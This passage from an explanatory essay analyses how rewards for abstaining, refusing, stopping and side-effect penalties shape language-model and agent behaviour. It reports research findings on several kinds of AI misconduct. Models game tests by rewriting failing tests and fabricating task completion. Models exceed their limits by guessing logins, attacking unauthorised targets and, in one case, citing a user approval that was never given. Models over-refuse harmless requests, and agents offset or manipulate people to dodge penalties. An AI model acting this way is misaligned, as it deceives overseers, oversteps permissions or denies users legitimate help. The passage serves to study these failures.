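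Once the model abstains on every attempt in a group, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from that question. Many training setups also have a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that this pull can vanish together with the reward signal, a problem that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) identified. The model trained at a penalty of 10 escaped this trap, although *KARL* describes it as irreversible.

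One proposed fix gives each question its own reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 set the confidence threshold for answering at 50% regardless of difficulty, and it adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's own attempts succeed. But if the principal values the three outcomes at 1, 0 and −1, 50% is the right threshold for every question. The adjustment may help a model learn, but it shouldn't change how anyone scores the finished model.

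Teaching abstention by example can also go wrong. In *R-Tuning*, as Wei and colleagues implemented it, a model learns to say "I don't know" to the training questions it failed in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the Llama model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6%, so learning to abstain on facts doesn't have to damage mathematics.

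### Do models abstain at the intended threshold?

Stating the penalty in the prompt would be much easier than training a model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference, even though it raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 99%.

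The four models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A model's ignorance may be easier to detect on obscure facts than on mathematics problems, where the model can always produce a plausible calculation.

A model could answer too often because it overestimates its chance of being right or because it doesn't act on a good estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found evidence of the second cause. As penalties rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same and remained equally useful for ranking their answers, but the models still failed to abstain. At penalties of 10 or higher, the best policy would have earned them much more. Like the negotiators that had accurate information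 about their opponents, the models made poor use of the information they had.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the threshold of Google's Gemma 3 27B directly. With no stated threshold, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, and a correct answer is worth 1 and abstaining 0, the model behaved as though a wrong answer were worth about −0.63. Nobody had specified that value, so it presumably came from training. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model took it into account but gave its own confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

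Training on several penalties at once doesn't yet solve the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one mathematics model with a different penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

Even a model that applies the threshold perfectly will make mistakes if its confidence is *miscalibrated*, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its actual chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, so that the threshold is 75%. If a model answers medical questions with 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per answer, when abstaining would earn 0. Raising the threshold to 95% would stop these answers. But if the model is right 90% of the time when it answers geography questions with 90% confidence,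 the higher threshold would also block those answers, which average 0.6 points each.

No single reward for abstaining can correct errors in confidence that vary by subject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Its tests used satellite and aerial images, but the reasoning applies to any system that estimates its own chance of being right.

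A developer can also take the decision to abstain away from the answering model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only to answer correctly, then used a separate estimate of its confidence to withhold doubtful answers. They compared this method with three kinds of abstention training on three models and three sets of factual questions. In each comparison, they set the confidence threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Their method's error rate was on average 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though it was lower than TruthRL's in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

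They also asked why TruthRL does better than withholding answers from an untrained model. With a good confidence estimate, 84.6% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for the questions on which TruthRL's models abstained. So TruthRL's models were no better at choosing when to abstain, and did better because they gave more correct answers.

An outside threshold is useful because each principal can set its own. A hospital could set 95% and a quiz app 30% while using the same model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed, but in Wei and colleagues' experiment the abstention rate more than doubled. Given these inconsistent results, a developer can't rely on a particular reward to produce a particular threshold.

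### How the reward for refusing produces over-refusal

In refusal, the uncertainty is about harm. Suppose a model earns h for helping with a harmless request, −c for helping with a harmful one and r for refusing. If the chance of harm is q, helping earns (1 − q) × h − q × c on average. The model should therefore refuse when

q > (h − r) / (h + c).

With h = 1 and c = 9, a model with no reward for refusing (r = 0) should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. Raising r to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 5%, and at r = 1 the model should refuse anything with the slightest chance of harm.

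*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests. Suppose 100 users ask similar questions about household chemicals, and 7 of them intend harm. Helping all of them earns 93 − 7 × 9 = 30 points, which beats refusing if a refusal is worth 0. But a model that gets 0.5 per refusal earns 50 points by refusing all of them. It turns away 93 harmless users to stop 7 harmful ones, even though the developer's values for h and c make helping worthwhile.

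A developer might have set r at 0.5 simply to reward the model for recognising danger. Rewarding only correct refusals avoids most of the problem. If refusing a harmful request earns 0.5 and refusing a harmless one earns 0, the threshold is 1 / 10.5, or about 9.5%, almost the same as with no reward. This requires the developer to know which training requests are harmful, and wrong labels bring the over-refusal back. User ratings can instead discourage refusals, since people in the studies described earlier disliked them even when refusing may have been right.

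The wording of a request can change the model's estimate of q without changing what the answer would enable someone to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to choose between complying and refusing, fully answered the prompt that resembled an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. If the reward depends on the user's apparent intention, the same model can help an attacker who words a request carefully and refuse a hobbyist who words it clumsily.

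### Rewarding partial help

OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, judges the answer instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, its reward is

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the safety policy has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. The helpfulness score is high if the response either does what the user asked or supports the user's underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer.

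For example, suppose a user asks about a computer virus, and the answer could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. A full answer with dangerous details might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and earn a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.1. A general explanation of how such viruses spread might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.6. Refusing no longer has a fixed reward, and a model that can give a useful partial answer has little incentive to refuse outright.

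The formula has a weakness when the model is unsure whether an answer is safe. A severe violation earns 0, the same as a useless response, rather than a negative reward like the −9 in the earlier example. If a full answer earns 1 when safe and a helpful refusal earns 0.5, the model earns more on average by giving the full answer unless the chance of a severe violation exceeds 50%. The model can reduce this uncertainty by checking its draft against the written policy, which is easier than guessing a stranger's intentions. But if the policy is unclear, the model still has an incentive to take large risks because its reward never goes below zero.

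In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sorted by apparent intent. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal activity.

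Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and ambiguous prompts and by more than 1 point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and adds a point or two for safety advice or alternatives. Safe completion rewards the same behaviour. The small gain on benign prompts suggests that the refusal-trained version wasn't refusing many plainly harmless requests, or that safe completion did little to reduce those refusals.

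Ratings by human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the main result. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

Safe completion also made the remaining failures less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled experiment showed a shift in the same direction. A yes-or-no reward that penalises every unsafe answer equally can't teach a model to make its unsafe answers less harmful.

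A model can offer partial help while still refusing a request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes so that its refusals explain more and offer constructive alternatives. This makes refusals more useful to harmless users, but it doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so it can't correct a model that refuses too much or too little.

### What carries over from bargaining

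The same acceptance rule applies to saying "I don't know" and to refusing. As with the camera agents, a wrong reward causes mistakes only on cases between the model's threshold and the right one, so a test with only easy questions or plainly harmless requests won't reveal the error.

When a model answers factual questions, the effect on terms mostly disappears because there is no counterparty to make a better offer. Raising the reward for abstaining therefore has none of the strategic benefit that a stubborn delegate can bring its principal. It only changes which questions the model answers, so the best reward is the true value of abstaining, apart from any adjustment for miscalibration or difficulties in training.

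Asking a model again after it abstains makes the exchange somewhat like a negotiation. When a model abstained on a logic puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 attempts in all. For the model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Because correct answers rose by 15 points and wrong answers by 4, asking again is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 3.75 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A user who keeps asking until the model answers can undo the caution that a higher penalty was meant to produce.

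Users can also rephrase a request after a refusal. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries five wordings has a 67% chance of getting an answer. The people who try again may also differ from those who give up. Suppose the model refuses the 100 users who asked about household chemicals, and all 7 with harmful intentions try again but only 20 of the others do. The chance of harm is then 26% among the repeated requests, up from 7% among the original ones and above the 10% threshold. Repeating a request is evidence of harmful intent in this example, but a harmless user who returns with a good explanation may deserve more trust than before. In Kireyev's chat logs, refusals sometimes made users less likely to write again, but the logs don't reveal whether the ones who left were harmless.

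When a model can give partial help, the user can bargain over how much. The user and the operator may both prefer a general answer to a refusal, but the user may want more detail than the operator considers safe. If the model adds a little detail each time the user insists, the user has a reason to keep insisting. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that begin with a legitimate-sounding purpose and then push from general discussion towards exact materials and quantities. A limit on detail that holds under pressure works like Schelling's commitments, because a user who knows about it has less to gain from pushing. Testers should therefore measure what a model gives away over a whole conversation, including after repeated and reworded requests, since it may later provide details that it withheld at first.

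## Why do agents force a task through instead of stopping?

A model that can't answer a question has to guess or abstain, but an agent that can't complete a task can often make it look finished. A coding agent can alter a failing test, and an agent booking travel can report a reservation it never made. The incentive to do this depends partly on the reward for stopping, which in reinforcement learning is zero unless the developer sets another value.

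### The zero after the last step

Reinforcement learning divides an agent's experience into *episodes*, each typically one attempt at a task. Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Episodes differ in length, so researchers need a convention for what follows the last step. In the usual one, described in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017), the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where every further reward is zero.

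As in Knox and colleagues' grid example, the effect of that zero depends on what the agent earns by continuing. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and has a 60% chance of success, which earns a reward of 1. The agent can also quit after one step, or idle until the episode ends at step 100. The table gives the average undiscounted return and shows the agent's best choice in bold.

| Reward per step | Quit after one step | Do the work | Idle until step 100 |
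|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0.60** | 0 |
| −0.04 | **−0.04** | −0.20 | −4.00 |
| +0.04 | 0.04 | 1.40 | **4.00** |

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified and analysed this bias in imitation learning. In the methods they studied, the agent's reward is a second network's score of how closely each step resembles an expert's. One common scoring formula never goes below zero, so an agent can gain by prolonging the episode. In their example, the expert takes one step to a halfway point and another to the goal, for a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to the start once before finishing gets about 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first step twice. A formula that is always negative instead encourages the agent to end the episode early.

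The bias can even look like skill. An agent controlling a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score when the second network gave it the same positive reward at every step. The agent had no information about the expert, but it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. If that state yields r per step forever, ending the episode is worth γr / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward of only 0.006 per step makes stopping worth about 0.6. In tests with a simulated robot arm, an agent with the always-positive reward completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected agent learned quickly.

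Scoring zero for running out of time can also encourage recklessness near a deadline. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, an agent drives behind a slow queue of cars and earns 1 only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place 50% of the time. Overtaking does so 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a crash that ends the episode. With one place to go and two steps left, the agent should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved forward. With one step left, it should overtake, because crashing and running out of time both score 0. Waiting would be better on that last step only if a crash scored below −3.

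In another example from the same paper, a move adds 1 to the agent's reward but then subtracts 1 on every later step. An agent that knows when the episode will end makes this move on the last step, so the subtractions never happen. A false report at the end of a task works the same way if the developer scores the episode before anyone discovers the problem.

Pardo and colleagues also distinguish a real ending from a time limit set only for convenience in training. At such a limit, they recommend adding the algorithm's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this correction, a hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. If extra steps carry no penalty and an agent scores zero for both a timeout and a deliberate stop, then, like the buyers that haggled until the round limit, it has no reason to report a hopeless task early.

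### When a false finish pays

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a task that passes the developer's checks and 0 for an honest failure. It can also take a shortcut that makes the task look complete. The checks catch the shortcut with probability 0.2, and the agent then loses 1, so the average reward for the shortcut is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If honest work has a 10% chance of success, its average reward is only 0.1. The agent prefers stopping to the shortcut only if the reward for stopping is above 0.6.

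That reward also applies to tasks where no shortcut exists. If the agent must decide whether to try such a task before starting it, it turns down every one with less than a 60% chance of success. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it completes 36% fewer of these tasks than it would without the reward. On tasks that offer the shortcut, the same reward prevents almost no honest work, because without it the agent would have cheated on everything below 60%.

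A developer can instead make the shortcut worth less. If the penalty for getting caught is 4 instead of 1, the shortcut's average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so any positive reward for stopping beats it. Catching half of all shortcuts at the original penalty has the same effect. But a heavier penalty also lowers the average reward for honest work if the checks make mistakes. If the checks wrongly flag 5% of honest solutions, an honest solution is worth 0.90 on average with a penalty of 1 and 0.75 with a penalty of 4.

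### Paying only for justified stops

With a flat reward for stopping, the agent gets the same reward for recognising a hopeless task as for giving up on an easy one. Suppose the developer instead checks each stop and gives a reward of 0.7 only if the check finds that the task was impossible. The check accepts 95% of justified stops and 5% of unjustified ones. The table compares the agent's average rewards.

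| Task | Honest work | Shortcut | Stopping, flat reward of 0.65 | Stopping, 0.7 if justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.665 |
| Possible, 10% chance of success | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| Possible, 50% chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| Possible, 80% chance | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.035 |

With the flat reward, the agent stops on every task except the one with an 80% chance of success. With the checked reward, it stops only on the impossible task and works on all the others if they have no shortcut. If there is a shortcut, the agent still takes it on the tasks with 10% and 50% chances. Checking the stops prevents laziness, but the agent is still tempted to cheat on hard tasks. If the developer also raises the penalty for a caught shortcut to 4, the agent stops on the impossible task and works honestly on all the others.

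To check whether an agent was right to stop, the developer has to know whether the task was possible. The easiest way is to make some tasks impossible on purpose and mix them with possible ones that look similar. The developer also has to know that the task was already impossible when the agent started. Otherwise an agent could break a tool it needs and collect the reward for stopping.

Checking this requires an independent record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account isn't enough. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) provides three training tasks in which the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and only such a record can reveal the violation. In one task, about reporting test results honestly, the agent gets three more turns to write its report after its 24 steps run out, so it can still be honest about unfinished work. The tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40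 other scripted ones, and some part of the reward should reduce the score of each of those 40 to zero.

A good report makes it easier to check an agent's decision to stop. In one version of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, an agent that stops has to name the precondition that failed, the value that caused the failure, and what must happen before the analysis can resume. Someone can compare each of these with the data, which they couldn't do if the agent only wrote "I was unable to complete the task."

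### What agents do with impossible coding tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so any model that passed must have taken a shortcut. For 349 tasks from real software projects, they confirmed that neither the known correct solution nor an unchanged program passed the new tests.

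GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Models on the 349 tasks already had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the software made them continue for a fixed number of turns and reported a failure after each unsuccessful submission, so a model that tried to stop couldn't end the session. Zhong and colleagues then let a model that found an error end the session at once by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change was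 much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

The exit was added through a software change, without any training or reward for using it. Whether a model uses it therefore still depends on habits from its earlier training, which may be why the same exit worked so differently across models.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, the prompt's wording strongly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Asking a model to pass all the tests effectively defines success as passing them, even if the next sentence forbids modifying them.

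Other ways to reduce cheating also reduced useful work. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the share of solvable tasks completed from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

An agent may also be allowed to stop but get feedback that favours a shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Every agent could write ABORT and explain why the task was impossible. The experimenters labelled a program accepted if it passed the visible tests. Correct solutions failed those tests, so only a shortcut could earn approval.

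### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit quit option outside programming in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important information, such as which of two people should get access to a house. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

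Telling the agents that they could quit at any time raised safety by only 0.17 on average. A stronger prompt, which said they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety without quit option, with stronger prompt | Helpfulness without, with | Tasks it quit |
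|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0% |

Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the simple option to a "compulsion to act". The acceptance rule suggests a similar explanation. The simple option permits quitting without specifying its value, so a model trained mostly on completed tasks may still treat quitting as failure. The stronger prompt specifies that the principal would rather have no result than a risky one.

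The extra instructions in *DMAIC-Bench* also mention the score. They state that "a report that stops early is not penalised for being short" and that the agent gets no reward for continuing past a failed precondition. But the same paragraph also gives the agent permission to stop and explains when to do so. The scoring information, the permission or the explanation could each change the agent's behaviour, so measuring the effect of the payoff alone would require separate prompts.

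Training can include impossible tasks without paying the agent for recognising them. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents partly on tasks that they can't complete. A completed task earns up to 1, with deductions for taking too many steps or repeating the same call. An uncompleted one earns

0.3 × the share of the required actions that the agent performed,

again with a deduction for repetition. An agent that performs half the required actions and then stops gets 0.15, whether the rest was impossible or it simply gave up. The paper states plainly that the reward has no positive term for a correct stop. Separate rules tell the agent to stop once it has tried the available routes, so if it learns to do so, the reward for stopping can't take the credit.

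Another purpose of the partial credit was to give the algorithm different rewards to compare on 38% of the training tasks, where every attempt would otherwise have earned the same reward. By adding it, the developers also set a payoff for giving up.

### What developers found in their own models

Anthropic (2025) was already testing Claude on impossible coding tasks in May 2025, when it published the system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a case where training rewarded a model for forcing its way through. A small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no login details. An agent that stopped there earned no reward for completing the task, while one that guessed its way in could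 go on to finish it.

Anthropic then built a test with login screens in settings that hadn't shown this problem in training. All of its released models tried to find or guess login details in every test run, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps to get around the barrier in about 20% of them. Because every model did this, the test can't show how much the faulty tasks in this training run contributed.

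An audit found that around half of the environments for training computer use either rewarded this behaviour or allowed it, and Anthropic temporarily removed them. Earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models that couldn't find some of the shortcuts. A set of tasks can therefore become unsafe without anyone changing it, because shortcuts become more likely to work as models improve, while the reward for stopping remains zero.

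Successful cheating was rare in a large group of coding environments. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, and Anthropic's classifier flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in environments that recent models shared, although whether a flagged attempt is bad often depends on context.

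Over-eager behaviour also appeared in Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model cited as approval a quotation the user had never written. The deletion was meant to free computing capacity for the user's own experiment. We would expect this from an agent that values completion highly and stopping very little, even if it has no hidden goal.

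OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test begins just after the agent meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Another test used extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier but unauthorised target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, although Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI ran both tests at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards it uses in its products.

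Astra's chance of succeeding honestly in the hacking exercises was lower than the 10% in the earlier example, yet it didn't take the shortcut. OpenAI writes that Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Those penalties could explain the improvement over Sol by lowering the value of shortcuts, without any reward for stopping, though Astra's training also differed from Sol's in other ways.

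An agent can also pause and ask, which is a much smaller loss than abandoning the task. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. Instructions on when to ask for the user's approval reduced this to 8.0%. Astra's rate, already low at 3.4%, fell only to 3.0%.

Newer models aren't always better at stopping. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model took shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt against such behaviour lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks, a similar prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what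 the user intended in coding tasks.

### Does paying for stopping make agents lazy?

The earlier example, where the agent abandoned every task below 60%, assumed that it had to decide before starting. Most agents can try first and stop later. If an attempt costs k, succeeds with probability p, and leaves the agent free to stop for a reward of w if it fails, trying is worthwhile when

p × (1 − w) > k.

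If there is no penalty for trying (k = 0), the agent tries any task with some chance of success, as long as w is below 1. With k = 0.1, it tries tasks with more than a 10% chance of success when w is 0, and more than a 25% chance when w is 0.6. At w = 0.9 it never tries. Laziness is therefore mainly a danger when the reward for stopping is nearly as large as the reward for success, or when the developer also penalizes each step heavily.

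The measured losses from adding an option to stop are mostly small. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss on solvable tasks as "relatively small" and recommend including the option. Bonagiri and colleagues found an average loss of 0.03 in helpfulness, but that average includes models that almost never quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, while the open-weight ones gained 0.04. GPT-4o lost 0.31, over a quarter of its helpfulness. All 144 tasks contained a risk, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the same prompt would make an agent quit ordinary work.

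*CURA* (2026) uses a separate check for whether a computer task is possible, so the decision doesn't depend on the agent's own incentives. On a benchmark of 361 tasks, 27 of them impossible, the check refused 20 of the impossible tasks and none of the others. The agent falsely claimed success on all seven that the check missed, at 2.8 times the cost of an average task. If the check reaches its limit of 20 turns, it treats the task as possible, which makes false refusals less likely but lets some impossible tasks through.

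*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) defines the *false continue rate* as the share of impossible tasks that an agent keeps working on. As with losing deals, testers also need to count the opposite error, abandoning a task that can be done.

None of these experiments trained an agent with a reward for justified stopping, so their small losses are weak evidence of what such a reward would do. Research on abstention gives more reason for caution, since one small model trained with a heavy penalty for errors declined every puzzle, including many it could have solved. A developer could test for the same problem by training copies of an agent with different stopping rewards and giving each copy pairs of tasks that look alike, one possible and one impossible. If the copies trained with higher rewards stop more often on both tasks, they have learned to give up rather than to recognise impossible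 tasks.

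## What should count as doing nothing when side effects are penalised?

An agent can finish a task honestly and still do damage along the way. A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase, and an assistant that reschedules one meeting may cancel the whole series. Developers can't list every kind of damage in advance and deduct points for each, so researchers proposed a general penalty for changing the world. To apply that penalty, developers must define what the world would be like without the change.

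### A price on changing the world

The usual reward is

task reward − λ × distance from the baseline.

The *baseline* is the state of the world that the developer compares against, and the weight λ sets the price of departing from it.

If the baseline is the world without the agent's actions, an agent that does nothing pays no penalty and earns no task reward, so its payoff is 0 at any weight. Suppose a task earns 1 and its side effects measure 0.6. With a weight of 1, acting is worth 0.4 and the agent acts. With a weight of 2, acting is worth −0.2 and the agent does nothing. In the terms of the acceptance rule, the agent acts only if

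task reward > w + λ × side effects.

The penalty therefore has the same effect as a walk-away payoff that is higher for more disruptive actions.

A side-effect penalty is usually meant to make the agent do the task more cleanly, not to stop it from doing the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a vase in the agent's path with the eggs in an omelette. The agent can walk around the vase, but it can't make the omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, whereas a large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty for the eggs. In the numerical example, suppose a careful route earns 0.9 and has side effects of only 0.2. The agent takes that route if the penalty weight is between 0.25 and 4.5. It takes the fast route at lower weights and does nothing at higher ones.

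Sometimes no penalty weight will make the agent take the safer route. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that almost any action can change a great deal in a chaotic environment, down to the details of the weather. If these unavoidable changes add 4 to the side effects of both routes, the agent takes the fast route at weights up to about 0.22 and does nothing at higher ones. If a developer starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent becomes useful, the agent will go straight from doing nothing to taking the harmful fast route. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. One proposed remedy is to compare the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, so that random changes in the weather mostly cancel out.

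### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In a small simulated restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called *interference*. With this baseline, an agent that does nothing can receive a payoff below 0 because of what other people do.

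The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for every step that the vase stays whole. At 0.05 per step, keeping the vase safe for 18 steps brings a penalty of 0.90. If the agent puts it back on the belt and the world matches the baseline after two steps, the penalty is only 0.10. The agent therefore does better by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then letting it break, which researchers call *offsetting*. This happens because the developer rewarded saving the vase but gave no reward for the vase staying whole.

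To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would be penalised as a new change.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, only the vase's position changes at first. When the vase falls some steps later, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the agent is not penalised for the breakage. The standard remedy is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, assuming the agent takes no further action in either case, and to compare the two.

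Even this can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door. By the time it is outside, it has already received the penalty and the broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the vase stays intact if the agent never leaves home.

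Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo the effects of the steps it took towards its goal, such as opening the door, but not the effects of achieving it, such as the vase being safe. Telling the two kinds of effect apart requires a model of what causes what. It also requires a clear point at which the task is complete, which a continuing job such as running a factory doesn't have.

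Other people's reactions create a similar dilemma. If the stepwise baseline treats whatever people do next as part of the normal course of events, an agent can avoid the penalty by getting someone else to make the change. The online discussion of *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls this an incentive for manipulation and suggests the inaction baseline probably avoids it. But that baseline brings back the offsetting problem.

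### How far is the world from the baseline?

The developer also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. One obvious measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

*Relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper, instead counts the options that the agent has destroyed. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the journey takes, where γ is slightly below 1. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The distance is

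the average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(now; s)).

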